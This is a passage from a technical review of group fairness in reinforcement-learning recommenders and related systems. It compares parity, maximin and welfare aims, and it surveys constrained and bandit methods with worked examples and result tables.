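Scarce data is the most likely cause. Suppose group B could reach 7.53 but its learned policy reaches only 6.5, while group A gets 8.59. Better learning for B could then close about half of the gap without any loss to A. If users in the two groups respond alike in similar situations, matching their features could let the shared Q-network apply what it learned from A's larger dataset to B. Chi and colleagues cut one group's data to a tenth, so this benefit was possible in their tests. But each alignment step changes only the better-off group's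 extractor, so B can benefit only through later updates of the shared network. If the groups respond differently, estimates learned from A's data could make B's recommendations worse.

Readers can still tell whether this happened from results that give only the overall return and the gap. The worse-off group's return equals the overall return minus λ times the gap, where λ is the better-off group's share of users, so the worse-off group gains only if the overall return falls by less than λ times the reduction in the gap. If the better-off group makes up 80% of users and the gap shrinks by 1, a fall of 0.5 in the overall return means the worse-off group gained 0.3. A fall of 0.8 means pure levelling down, and a larger fall means both groups lost.

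De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance over time, for example by keeping users satisfied and discouraging creators from leaving. This is compatible with the proof. A fairness rule can raise total long-term return only if the platform was not already maximising it, and in practice platforms commonly pursue a different goal or learn poorly.

### Other aims than parity

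Parity is one of several ways to decide between groups. A platform could instead maximise the worst-off group's return, maximise a welfare function that gives extra weight to low returns, or keep each group close to its own best. With separate policies, all of these aims accept giving each group its best return, M₀ and M₁. Parity alone rejects that outcome when the gap exceeds ε. The other aims conflict mainly when the groups share a policy, as the two-item example shows:

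| Aim under a shared policy | Share of X | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average over users | 100% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Exact parity | 14% | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| Highest return for the worst-off group | 14% | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| Highest product of the two returns | 42% | 0.767 | 0.575 |
| Smallest maximum shortfall from a group's own best | 57% | 0.829 | 0.529 |

Parity is easy to audit because it needs only the two groups' returns. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such measures are a useful warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways. Parity also gives a platform a strong reason to improve its service to the worse-off group. With separate policies and a binding limit, raising M₁ by 1 lets both groups' returns, and therefore the overall return, rise by 1. Without the limit, the overall return would rise only by the worse-off group's share of users, or 0.2 if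 that group makes up 20%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' main objection is that parity can come from levelling down, which makes people worse off without helping anyone. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern and can stigmatise groups. A dull film recommendation does less harm than a missed cancer, but a smaller gap between groups can hide either harm. They therefore object to studies that report only the gap.

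**Maximising the worst-off group's return**, or maximin, lowers a better-off group's return only when that helps the worst-off group. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls. They imagine someone designing a society they will have to live in. A designer who expected a random position in that society would maximise the average, while one who expected the worst position would choose maximin.

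Maximin can require an extreme sacrifice from one group for a small gain to another. It ranks returns of 5.1 and 5.1 above returns of 9 and 5, taking 3.9 from one group to give the other 0.1. Cousins and colleagues point out that a group that is very hard to satisfy could absorb the platform's whole effort. Maximin also allows needless losses, because in the group-aware example it ranks giving A 1 and giving A 0.7 equally. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a stricter version, which rejects any outcome in which some group could do better without lowering the worst-off group's score.

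**Welfare functions** offer intermediate choices. Cousins and colleagues describe two families. For G groups with non-negative returns η₁, …, η_G, the power mean is

W_p = ((η₁ᵖ + … + η_Gᵖ)/G)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average of the groups' returns, and at p = 0 it is the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, which gives the highest product in the table. Low returns count for more as p falls, and as p approaches minus infinity only the lowest return counts. The Gini family sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. In both families, moving return from a better-off group to a worse-off one never lowers welfare, provided the move doesn't reverse their order.

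Cousins and colleagues show that when the groups share transitions, a platform can maximise any suitably smooth, concave welfare function by substituting it for the weighted sum in the occupancy programme. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that fixed weights on the groups' returns cannot express Nash welfare or maximin, and develop a method that learns to pursue such aims from a fixed dataset. In the two-item example, almost any fixed weights lead to showing everyone only X or only Y, rather than the mix that maximises the product of the groups' returns.

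A welfare function makes the trade-off explicit, but someone has to choose the function, and small differences in its weights can change the outcome. Under the Gini rule in the two-item example, a weight of 0.55 on the lower return leads to X for everyone, with returns of 1 and 0.4. A weight of 0.6 leads to equal returns of 0.657. Cousins and colleagues think that society, not algorithm designers, should ideally make this choice. Averaging over groups also gives a person in a small group more weight than one in a large group. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a Gini setting close to maximin, with a weight of 1 on the lowest return and a small positive weight on the others, which removes maximin's indifference to needless losses.

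Welfare can also depend on when the platform starts counting rewards. Cousins and colleagues consider two groups that each earn 1 from a different item and nothing from the other's. If one group starts with an extra reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 the maximin policy compensates by showing that group's item only 44% of the time afterwards. A platform that recalculated the policy from the present at every step would ignore the head start and go back to showing each item 50% of the time.

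**Each group's shortfall**, M_g − η_g, measures how far the platform falls below the best it could do for that group. In the example where parity is impossible, both shortfalls are zero because no recommendation could raise either group's return. Shortfalls also remove some differences in how people use a rating scale. If women give half a star less than men for the same enjoyment, their actual and best returns fall by the same amount, so their shortfall does not change. Parity and maximin would treat the lower ratings as lower enjoyment.

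A group whose best achievable return, M_g, is low can have no shortfall and still get poor service. If a platform offers few films that older users enjoy, their M_g is low partly because of the platform's own choices. M_g is also hard to estimate for a small group. A platform that has never found the films a group would love will underestimate both M_g and the shortfall.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group instead. With a floor of 0.5 in the two-item example, the best shared policy shows X two thirds of the time and gives A 0.867 and B 0.5. This avoids lowering one group merely to match another, but the platform must justify the floor, and the rule allows any gap between groups that meet it.

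## Which methods constrain the returns themselves?

A platform can limit the gap in returns directly, without making the groups' visits or features alike. The groups can still differ in ways that do not affect reward, and the limit has no further effect once the gap is small enough. One method guarantees, with high probability, that the gap stays within the limit throughout training, but only in small problems and only if the platform starts with a fair policy. Researchers have tested these methods on loans, admissions, simulated robots and games, but apparently not on recommenders.

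### Parity limits when the model is known

In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), the published version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu use the term demographic parity for their limit on the gap in average returns between groups. They also define a version of equality of opportunity, which compares average returns only among people who start out qualified, such as applicants who are likely to repay a loan.

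Parity is sometimes impossible, but Wen and colleagues prove that a fair policy always exists if a person's reward depends only on the action. For example, if every loan offer gives the applicant a reward of 1, a bank can equalise offers by ignoring everything it knows about its applicants. This approach doesn't work for a recommender, because users may value the same film differently.

Their main algorithm is a linear programme like the one in the previous section. They prove that it finds the best policy within the limit for "separable" MDPs, in which nobody changes group and everyone has the same transition probabilities. The variant of the engaged/bored example in which group B differs only in starting bored is separable, but the original isn't, because the two groups' transitions differ.

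The programme itself does not seem to require the groups to share transitions, because each group's counts satisfy their own equations. However, the published proof covers only the separable case.

The test is a lending simulation in which the bank knows only two numbers about an applicant, α and β, and estimates the chance of repayment as α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. A refusal adds τ to β, because Wen and colleagues assume that being refused makes later loans harder to repay. An applicant with α = 3 and β = 1 has an estimated chance of 75%, which rises to 80% after repayment and falls to 60% after a default. With τ = 0.5, a refusal lowers it to 67%.

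Wen and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One assumed that decisions never change applicants and learned unfair policies. The other assumed that applicants could change in the worst possible way at every step, and its policies were fair but earned the bank much less. Wen and colleagues also give a more general algorithm that doesn't need a known model, but it may not find the best policy.

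### Staying within the limit while learning

Satija and colleagues allow each group its own transitions, and they require the gap to stay within the limit even while the platform is still learning what those transitions are. For any number of groups, they require

|J_i − J_j| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j,

where J_i is group i's return over a session of fixed length.

An ordinary constrained MDP limits the total of one quantity, such as the number of advertisements in a session, in a single environment. A parity limit compares totals from two different groups of people, whose environments may differ. When the platform has to estimate both totals, it must also decide whether each estimate could be too high or too low.

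Suppose the gap in returns between two groups may be at most 0.8. A policy's estimated returns are 5.0 for group A and 4.6 for group B, and each estimate could be off by 0.3. Reinforcement learning often handles uncertainty by optimism, which means assuming the highest plausible return so that the program tries promising actions. Applying optimism to both groups gives 5.3 and 4.9, so the estimated gap is still 0.4. But the true returns could be 5.3 and 4.3, a gap of 1.0, which is over the limit. To reject policies like this one, Satija and colleagues use the high estimate for one group and the low estimate for the other, then repeat the check with the groups swapped.

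For a given group, state, action and step, let N be the number of past observations. The high and low estimates of the reward are

r̂ ± (1 + G × S × H) × √(C/N),

where r̂ is the average observed reward, G the number of groups, S the number of states and H the number of steps in a session. C is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with the size of the problem. The factor in brackets allows for errors in the estimated transitions as well as in the rewards.

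Before each session, the algorithm does the following:

1. Update the estimated rewards and transitions from all earlier sessions.
2. Calculate the largest plausible gap under a starting policy that is known to be fair. If it exceeds (ε + ε₀)/2, where ε₀ is that policy's true gap, use the starting policy again to collect more data.
3. Otherwise, find all policies whose largest plausible gap is at most ε.
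4. Use the one with the highest optimistic return.

The algorithm therefore applies the limit to the most cautious estimate of the gap, but it chooses optimistically among the permitted policies so that it keeps exploring.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no session uses a policy that breaks the limit, for a risk level δ that the designer chooses. They also bound the regret, the total return lost compared with always using the best fair policy. For large numbers of sessions K, the bound grows as √K, so four times as many sessions halve the bound on the average loss per session. The main term is also inversely proportional to ε − ε₀, so learning may be slow if the starting policy only just meets the limit.

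### The need for a fair policy to start from

The guarantee requires a starting policy whose gap, ε₀, is known and below ε. Satija and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say they need it because an algorithm with no information about either group could break the limit in its first session.

A bank can meet the assumption by lending to everyone, but a recommender has no equally easy option. In the original engaged/bored example, every policy has a gap of 1.06, so no starting policy can meet a limit of 1. A real platform might start with its current recommender if that already meets the limit, but it would first have to measure the gap accurately. Random recommendations aren't necessarily fair either, as Satija and colleagues point out in criticizing an assumption in Wen and colleagues' method.

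### Results in small simulations

Satija and colleagues' first test has seven states in a row, like positions along a river. An agent swims left or right for ten steps and earns 0.01 per step at the left end, 0.1 halfway and 1 at the right end. One group moves more unpredictably and starts slightly further from the right end. Without a fairness limit, the best returns are 0.42 for this group and 3.19 for the other, a gap of 2.77.

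The starting policy had a gap of 0.1, and the limit on the gap was 1.1. Over 20,000 rounds of learning, the new algorithm broke the limit 3 times, all when it first stopped relying on the starting policy, after about 200 rounds. A version that treated its estimates as exact broke the limit about 2,500 times.

The proof does not cover this run, because Satija and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty margins by about 0.0003. They say the full margins would keep the algorithm on its starting policy for millions of rounds. With two groups, seven states and ten steps, the factor in brackets is 141. Even if the same state and action came up at all 200,000 steps available to one group, the margin for that pair would be about 1.5, more than the largest possible reward. The test supports checking the most unfavourable plausible gap, but it does not show that the guarantee is practical.

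The difficulty would be far greater in a recommender. With two groups, 1,000 states, 100 items and sessions of 32 recommendations, the factor is 64,001. The platform would need more than ten trillion observations of each state-item pair to shrink the margin to 0.1.

In the lending test, the two groups start with different credit scores, and refusals can lower the scores of only one group. The fairness limit applies to the number of loans that each group receives. The most profitable policy earned the bank 13.64. A fair policy earned 13.58, about 0.4% less, and shrank the gap in approvals by four fifths. The loss is much larger in the river test, where the platform and the groups have the same goal. There the limit lowers the better-off group's best return from 3.19 to about 1.52.

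### A version for neural networks

When a problem is too large for a linear programme, Satija and colleagues give each group its own policy network and change one group's policy at a time. They build on constrained policy optimisation, which Chi and colleagues could not get to converge on film and book ratings.

Define the advantage A(s, a) as the return from taking action a in state s minus the average return in that state under the current policy. If group i's policy changes and group j's does not, then

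new gap ≤ old gap + (1/(1 − γ)) × (average advantage) + (error term),

where the gap is group i's return minus group j's. The average uses the states that group i visits now and the actions that the new policy would choose there, so the platform can estimate it before trying the new policy. A matching lower bound covers the case where group i falls too far behind.

The error term arises because the new policy also changes which states the group visits. It shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one, but it includes the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99. An algorithm that enforced the full bound could therefore take only tiny steps. The practical versions leave out the error term and limit the size of each step instead.

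Both versions modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. One finds an ideal new policy and then fits the network to it. The other, called Lagrangian-PPO, uses adjustable penalties. With two groups, it updates the penalties for group i by

ν₁ ← ν₁ − α(ε − gap) and ν₂ ← ν₂ − α(ε + gap),

and keeps both at zero or above. The penalty ν₁ rises when group i is too far ahead, and ν₂ rises when it is too far behind. If the gap exceeds the limit by 2 and α = 0.01, ν₁ rises by 0.02 per update.

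These penalties can cause levelling down during training. When the platform and the users have the same reward, the penalties in effect multiply group i's advantage by 1 − ν₁ + ν₂. The better-off group's policy improves more slowly as ν₁ approaches 1, stops improving at 1 and gets worse above it. For the worse-off group, ν₂ raises the multiplier above 1, which can strengthen the policy updates but doesn't change the group's best policy.

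Satija and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated running robot with three groups: the standard robot, one with feet twice as large and one with ten times the friction. Ordinary PPO exceeded the limit of 1,000 on the gap in returns between groups, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training. In the maze from the previous section, the initial policy already exceeded the limit of 0.5, but both versions brought the gap down to the limit and kept it there.

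The limit held less well outside training. When the team trained each algorithm with one random seed and tested it in ten environments with other seeds, the fair versions came much closer to meeting the strictest limits than ordinary PPO did, but did not fully meet them. These results suggest that Chi and colleagues' failed attempt does not rule out constrained methods in general. However, a robot simulator differs greatly from a recommender with thousands of items, and in these experiments each group's policy learned from the same amount of data.

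### Comparing users by the rewards ahead of them

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use an ordinary learning algorithm but change the rewards and observations that it learns from. Their method, the Bisimulator, is based on the bisimulation distance described earlier. For a person from group i in state s and a person from group j in state s′, the distance under a given policy is

d((s, i), (s′, j)) = |R(s, i) − R(s′, j)| + γ W_d(T(s, i), T(s′, j)).

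R is the expected immediate reward and T is the distribution over next states. W_d is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses d to measure how far apart two next states are. Since d appears on both sides, the calculation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

The first pass gives 0 for two engaged users, one from each group, in the original engaged/bored example, because their immediate rewards are equal. The second pass gives 0.090 because group B's user is more likely to become bored, and the third gives 0.187. These values are the running totals of the weighted differences in the earlier step-by-step table, and they approach the full gap of 1.06.

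**Why the distance bounds the difference in returns.** Let V(s, i) be the return of a person from group i who is now in state s. The difference between two people's returns is the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the difference in their average later returns. Suppose that, looking n steps ahead, returns never differ by more than the n-th version of d. As a function of the next state, the return then has a slope of at most one under that distance, so the difference in average later returns is at most W_d. Adding the immediate rewards gives the same bound for n + 1 steps. The bound holds trivially for zero steps, so it holds for any number of steps, and in the limit

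|V(s, i) − V(s′, j)| ≤ d((s, i), (s′, j)).

The gap between whole groups is at most the Wasserstein distance between their starting states, again measured by d. If both groups have A's transitions but group B starts bored, the bound is 1.56, which equals the gap.

Unlike the visitation bound, the bisimulation bound does not count differences that never affect rewards, and it needs no separate assumption about how steeply rewards change between states. But it adds up absolute differences, so differences that cancel in the returns still increase the bound. In the earlier variant where group B's higher reward makes up for its lower engagement, the returns are equal, yet the bisimulation distance between two engaged users is about 2.1, not much better than the visitation bound of 2.6.

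### How the Bisimulator adjusts rewards and observations

Since the groups' states may barely overlap, the Bisimulator first pairs people by their rank within their own group. It might compare someone near the middle of one group's credit scores with someone near the middle of the other's. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Add a learned correction to the reward, and adjust it to reduce the difference in reward between paired people.
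3. Train a model to predict the next state for each group, and adjust the observations to bring paired people's predicted next states closer together.
4. Update the policy with any standard algorithm, using the corrected rewards and adjusted observations.

In the lending test, the observation is the credit score the bank sees. After a repayment, the method can raise that score by a different amount for each group, while the applicant's true chance of repaying stays the same. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare this to rules that let banks override a credit score in some circumstances.

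To save computation, step 3 measures the distance between predicted next states directly instead of using d, as the theory does. Training can therefore push comedy and drama viewers together even though their rewards are equal, just as aligning visits can.

Correcting the reward improves users' experience only if it leads the policy to act differently. In the original engaged/bored example, raising group B's reward for engagement from 1 to 1.14 would equalise the corrected returns, but no user would be better off because the recommendations in that example have no effect.

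### Results for lending and admissions

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan decisions per run, with one group at a disadvantage. They measured recall (the share of people who would repay a loan that get one) and the distance between the groups' final credit scores, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The comparison includes ELBERT-PO, a method that limits differences in how often groups benefit, and their own implementation of Satija and colleagues' Lagrangian-PPO.

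| Method | Bank's return | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group | Credit-score distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 3.02 |
| Lagrangian-PPO | 3,440 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 2.52 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.28 |
| PPO with Bisimulator | 3,583 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| PPO with Bisimulator, rewards only | 3,568 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.22 |

The Bisimulator removed the difference in recall, but the bank's return was about 7% lower than with ordinary PPO. ELBERT-PO did almost as well. Correcting only the rewards worked as well as the full method, so in this test the adjusted observations added little.

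High recall can be easy to achieve. A bank that approved every application would have a recall of 1 in both groups, however many borrowers defaulted. The bank's lower return suggests that the Bisimulator approved more bad loans.

In a harder version, repayment also depended on a hidden trait, conscientiousness. The Bisimulator again reached a recall of 1.00 for both groups, while PPO alone reached 0.35 for the disadvantaged group. Adding the Bisimulator to PPO raised the bank's return slightly, from 2,013 to 2,116. But adding it to a deep Q-network lowered the return slightly, from 2,131 to 2,086, so the PPO result is weak evidence that fairness raises profit.

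In the admissions test, applicants can pay to raise their test scores, and one group has less money. Ordinary PPO admitted 22% of the disadvantaged applicants who would have succeeded, and the Bisimulator admitted all of them. The average amount this group paid to get in fell from 1.83 to 1.18, and the college's return barely changed, from 193.9 to 192.4. The full method could also lower the price of raising a score for one group, which resembles a subsidy more than a change in what the college sees. Correcting rewards alone again worked about as well.

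The theory concerns the gap in returns between groups, but the main results report recall, credit scores and costs, not that gap. They are good evidence that the Bisimulator widens access in these simulations, but only indirect evidence about return parity. Lagrangian-PPO's weaker results call for the same caution, because its limit was on returns while the table reports recall.

### Several tasks, many groups and simple penalties

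*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* extends Satija and colleagues' algorithm to keep the gap in returns between any two groups within ε on every task. With three tasks and seven age groups, this means 63 limits, one for each of the 21 pairs of groups on each task. The paper proves that, with high probability, the algorithm violates none of these limits while learning, but the starting policy must now be fair on every task.

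The test adds a second task to the river simulation. The agent earns 1 for reaching the right end in the first task and 1 for passing the third position on the way there in the second. Satija and colleagues' algorithm, trained on the first task alone, kept the gap on that task small but clearly exceeded the limit on the second. The new algorithm had no significant violations on either. Because the two tasks are closely related, the result is a useful warning for platforms that measure both clicks and long-term engagement. The paper uses a recommender on such a platform to motivate the problem, but its tests use the river and simulated robots.

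Comparing every pair of groups becomes impractical when groups overlap. With ten yes-or-no attributes, people can belong to 59,048 groups defined by one or more attributes, which makes about 1.7 billion pairs. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* avoids these comparisons by maximising the return of the worst-off group. Its algorithms repeatedly solve ordinary single-reward problems, so they remain practical even with a very large number of groups. For large state spaces, the guarantees require the groups to have additional structure. The experiments use a simulated network in which well-connected members attract more connections.

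Fair-PPO, the penalty method from *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, is simpler. Its penalty has one part for differences in past rewards and another for differences in expected future rewards. In a simulated harvesting game, fair-PPO did better than ordinary PPO on every fairness measure tested, but agents with and without the protected attribute all earned less. The penalty's weight is fixed, so a designer must tune it by trial and error to meet a chosen limit.

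### How the methods compare

The table sets these methods beside Chi and colleagues' alignment method, the only one with a test on recommendation data.

| Method | What it controls | What it needs | Guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State visitation alignment | Distance between groups' learned features | Group labels and interaction data | None on the gap | Simulated users built from film and book ratings |
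| Wen and colleagues' linear programme | Gap in returns between two groups | Known rewards and transitions, few states | Best policy within the limit | Simulated loans |
| Satija and colleagues, small problems | Gap between every pair of groups | A fair starting policy with a known gap | No violations while learning, with high probability | River simulation, simulated loans |
| Satija and colleagues, neural networks | Gap between every pair of groups | Group labels, ideally a fair starting policy | Approximate at best | Simulated robots, maze |
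| Bisimulator | Differences in reward and next state between paired people | Group labels and rewards that can be changed | A bound on differences in return, but no set limit | Simulated loans and admissions |
| Multi-task version | Gap between every pair on every task | A starting policy that is fair on every task | No violations while learning, with high probability | River simulation, simulated robots |
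| Intersectional method | Return of the worst-off group | Group definitions and a solver for ordinary problems | Close to the best possible worst-off return | Simulated network |
| Fair-PPO | Penalty on differences in reward | Group labels and a penalty weight | None on the gap | Simulated harvesting game |

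## What changes when the system is live, groups overlap, or gender and age are unknown?

A live recommender learns from the people it serves. Many of them belong to several groups at once, and the platform often does not know their gender or age. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions one at a time, in settings where a recommendation earns an immediate reward and does not affect the user's later states (γ = 0). Most of the results here therefore concern gaps between groups in immediate reward or accuracy.

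### Learning from live users

In a contextual bandit, the platform sees some facts about each arriving user, recommends an item and observes the reward for that item only. Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, use this model for a service that recommends educational videos, where the reward is how much a student learns. They call the service fair if two groups have the same expected average reward, which is return parity with a single step and ε = 0.

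Their method, Fair-LinUCB, extends a standard algorithm called LinUCB. LinUCB represents each user-item pair as a list of numbers x and estimates the reward as a weighted sum of them, θ̂ₐ·x for item a. It then adds an optimistic margin m(x), which is large when the algorithm has little relevant data, and recommends the item with the highest total.

Fair-LinUCB adds a bonus for items that favour the group that is behind. Let Δₐ be the average reward that item a has earned from men minus the average it has earned from women. Then Fₐ = −Δₐ if men are ahead overall, and Fₐ = Δₐ if women are ahead. The algorithm recommends the item with the highest

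θ̂ₐ·x + m(x) + ½c(1 + Fₐ)m_min,

where c is the weight on fairness and m_min is the smallest margin among the available items.

Suppose women are ahead, c = 3 and m_min = 0.02. A video that has earned 0.6 from women and 0.9 from men gets a bonus of 0.039, while one that has earned 0.9 from women and 0.6 from men gets 0.021. The difference of 0.018 changes the recommendation only when the two videos' other scores are close.

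Fₐ depends on the item, not the visitor, so a video that suits men gets the same preference when a woman visits. The algorithm can therefore close the gap by showing women videos that suit them less.

Huang and colleagues found no public dataset that fitted the problem, so they simulated one. They used 100 YouTube videos, each with a speaker labelled male or female, and 5,000 people from US census data as students. The reward was 0.3 times the video's rating plus 0.4 times the student's education level, plus 0.3 if the student and speaker had the same gender. The table gives average rewards with c = 3.

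| Videos with a male speaker | LinUCB, men | LinUCB, women | Fair-LinUCB, men | Fair-LinUCB, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 50% | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| 70% | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.784 | 0.783 |

With 30% male speakers, men gained 0.017 and women lost 0.020. In this case, c = 2 left a gap of only 0.004 and brought the average reward closer to the best possible than LinUCB did. With an even split, both groups lost more than 0.1 to close a gap of 0.012. Both also lost when male speakers were the majority. Huang and colleagues note that a different weight might have worked better in these two cases.

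They also tried removing gender, and every feature closely correlated with it, from LinUCB's inputs. The gap hardly changed, falling from 0.037 to 0.035.

The theory covers total reward but not fairness. Huang and colleagues prove that regret, the reward lost compared with always recommending the best item for each user, grows over T visits no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound replaces a multiplying factor of 2 in LinUCB's bound with 2 + c, so at c = 3 it is 2.5 times as large, although they describe the difference as only an additive constant. The proof also assumes that all items share one set of weights, whereas the algorithm estimates a separate set for each item.

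The bound holds because the fairness bonus is at most c times a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. The shrinking margin also weakens the pressure towards parity. If regret per visit falls to zero, each group's average reward approaches the best the platform could give it, and the gap between the groups approaches the difference between those two best values. Under the theorem, parity can therefore last only if the groups' best rewards are equal. The simulations, with a few thousand visits each, were too short to test this.

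### Updating the model period by period

Many platforms use a predictive recommender and update it regularly with new data. Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, found that the accuracy gap between groups often persisted or grew as these updates went on. Their method, FADE, adds a fairness term to each update:

L = L_rec + λL_fair.

The recommendation loss L_rec is small when the items a user chose score higher than randomly drawn items. To calculate the fairness loss, the method puts each chosen item in a set with four random ones and estimates the probability H that the chosen item ranks first. It uses a smooth approximation of ranking, because gradient-based training cannot work with a ranking directly. If D is the average of H for the advantaged group minus the average for the disadvantaged group, then

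L_fair = log(1 + e^D).

This loss keeps falling past parity (D = 0) as the disadvantaged group pulls ahead, and its slope barely changes near that point, from 0.525 at D = 0.1 to 0.475 at D = −0.1. Yoo and colleagues rely on the recommendation loss to counteract this, since it tends to favour the advantaged group. Whether the two losses balance near parity depends on λ. The platform also has to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged.

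FADE was tested on men and women in MovieLens-1M and on customers with small and large body sizes at ModCloth, an online clothing shop. The model was trained on the earliest ratings. Most of the later ratings were split into seven periods, and the model was updated with each new period's data alone. Compared with the same updates without the fairness term, FADE reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 48.91% on average and overall accuracy by 2.44%. Accuracy rose by 2.06% for the disadvantaged groups and fell by 3.37% for the advantaged ones, so both changes narrowed the gap.

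Retraining on all past data with the same fairness term reduced the gap by a similar 47.60% and lowered accuracy by only about 0.5%. But each retraining took 824 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for a FADE update. Yoo and colleagues also prove error bounds that suggest combining the two methods. Updating on new data alone limits the influence of outdated tastes but accumulates errors from small samples, so the researchers recommend FADE updates until accuracy starts to fall, then retraining from scratch.

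This test uses fixed logs, so a bad recommendation in one period cannot make anyone leave before the next. The MovieLens periods may also be a poor measure of changing tastes. Fan and colleagues found that most users of a later version of the site entered all their ratings within a few days, so each new period may contain mostly new people.

FADE needs gender only during training. The trained model ranks items from what it has learned about each user, without looking up the user's group. Chi and colleagues' method needs the group at every recommendation.

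### Why ignoring groups can be costly

Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, study users who belong to several groups at once. In each round, one user arrives and receives a list of K items, and the platform sees only that user's ratings of those items. They prove that a group-blind policy can lose reward in every round, however much data it collects.

The proof is short. Let S be the list with the highest average value for the whole population, and call that value B. A group-blind policy chooses its list without knowing who has arrived, so its expected reward in any round is at most B. Now suppose one group makes up a share α of users, and its own best list is worth δ more to its members than S is. A policy that shows this list to the group and S to everyone else earns B + αδ. Over T rounds, the group-blind policy falls behind by at least

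αδT.

In the earlier two-item example, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, so the loss is 0.06 per user. The loss can be much larger. Suppose two thirds of users like only one set of five items, the rest like only another set of five, and each liked item is worth 1. The best group-blind list earns 3.33 per user on average, while a group-aware policy earns 5.

"Group-blind" is unusually strict here, because these policies ignore everything about the current user, including viewing history. A recommender that uses recent viewing history could avoid much of the loss without data on the user's gender or age. The result applies most directly to new users, for whom the platform has little other data.

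### Three ways to learn for overlapping groups

If groups don't overlap, a platform could run a separate learning algorithm for each. Overlap makes this harder, because eight groups can form up to 256 combinations, and some may have very few members. Ling and Ziani compare three group-aware algorithms. Each scores an item by its average rating so far plus a margin that is larger for items with fewer ratings.

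Intersection-Fitting keeps separate ratings for every combination of groups. A 30-year-old woman's ratings would help other women in their thirties but not men her age or older women. Ling and Ziani prove that the regret for each combination grows more slowly than the number of users, so the average loss per user shrinks toward zero. Learning can be slow for rare combinations.

**Inner–Outer** keeps one table of ratings for each basic group and one for all users. It builds a top list for each of the user's groups, shows the list with the highest average score, and updates only the table that list came from.

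**Group–Item** uses the same kind of tables but takes each item's highest score across the user's groups. One list can therefore combine items that different groups like.

Sharing ratings speeds up learning when people in a combination want roughly what their groups want, but it can also cause permanent errors. In Ling and Ziani's counterexample, the platform recommends one of two items:

| Users | Share | Value of item x | Value of item y |
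|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Both groups | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Group B only | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

Most ratings in group A's table come from people who belong only to A, so its average for x settles at 8/9 or higher, while no table's average for y can exceed 0.6. People in both groups therefore almost always get x, which is worthless to them. Group B's total regret grows by at least 0.05 per round, because a tenth of users keep losing 0.5.

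Small groups also face a worst-case loss that no algorithm can avoid. Ling and Ziani prove that, for a group with a share α of users, every algorithm has some case in which the group's regret over T total visits is at least proportional to √(αT). The group makes αT of those visits, so this minimum worst-case loss per visit doubles when the group is a quarter of the size.

### Results on books and board games

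Ling and Ziani ran two simulations. The Goodreads simulation uses real patterns of membership in eight book clubs but generates the ratings with a formula. It gives people in several clubs the average of those clubs' tastes, which suits the algorithms that share ratings. The BoardGameGeek simulation uses the average ratings that people gave to each combination of nine game themes, with random variation added. They removed games that nearly everyone liked, which makes personalisation more valuable.

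The table shows the average final regret for each combination of groups, with 15 items to choose from. Lower regret is better. The Goodreads runs had 200,000 rounds and the BoardGameGeek runs had 10 million, so the figures are not comparable between the two datasets.

| Algorithm | Goodreads, 1 book | Goodreads, 5 books | BoardGameGeek, 1 game | BoardGameGeek, 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 728 | 2,250 | 89,014 | 212,756 |
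| Intersection-Fitting | 514 | 615 | 36,948 | 33,921 |
| Inner–Outer | 44 | 1,097 | 61,128 | 79,981 |
| Group–Item | 44 | 13 | 61,128 | 74,248 |

Sharing ratings worked very well on Goodreads, at least for the Group–Item algorithm. Separate learning was better on BoardGameGeek, where a combination of groups could have different tastes from the groups themselves. With 72 games and a single recommendation, the algorithms that shared ratings had slightly more regret than the group-blind one (317,283 against 306,411).

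The advantage over the group-blind algorithm would probably be smaller for gender and age, because they are much weaker clues to people's tastes. Membership in a science-fiction book club directly indicates what a reader likes, and the BoardGameGeek groups are defined by the games people have rated. The algorithms are also designed to achieve high rewards rather than equal ones.

### Protecting groups without knowing who is in them

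When a platform has no group labels, it can try to protect every group above a certain size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, train a model to do well even if the mix of users changes in the worst way within a set limit. They minimise

sup E_Q[loss], over all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r,

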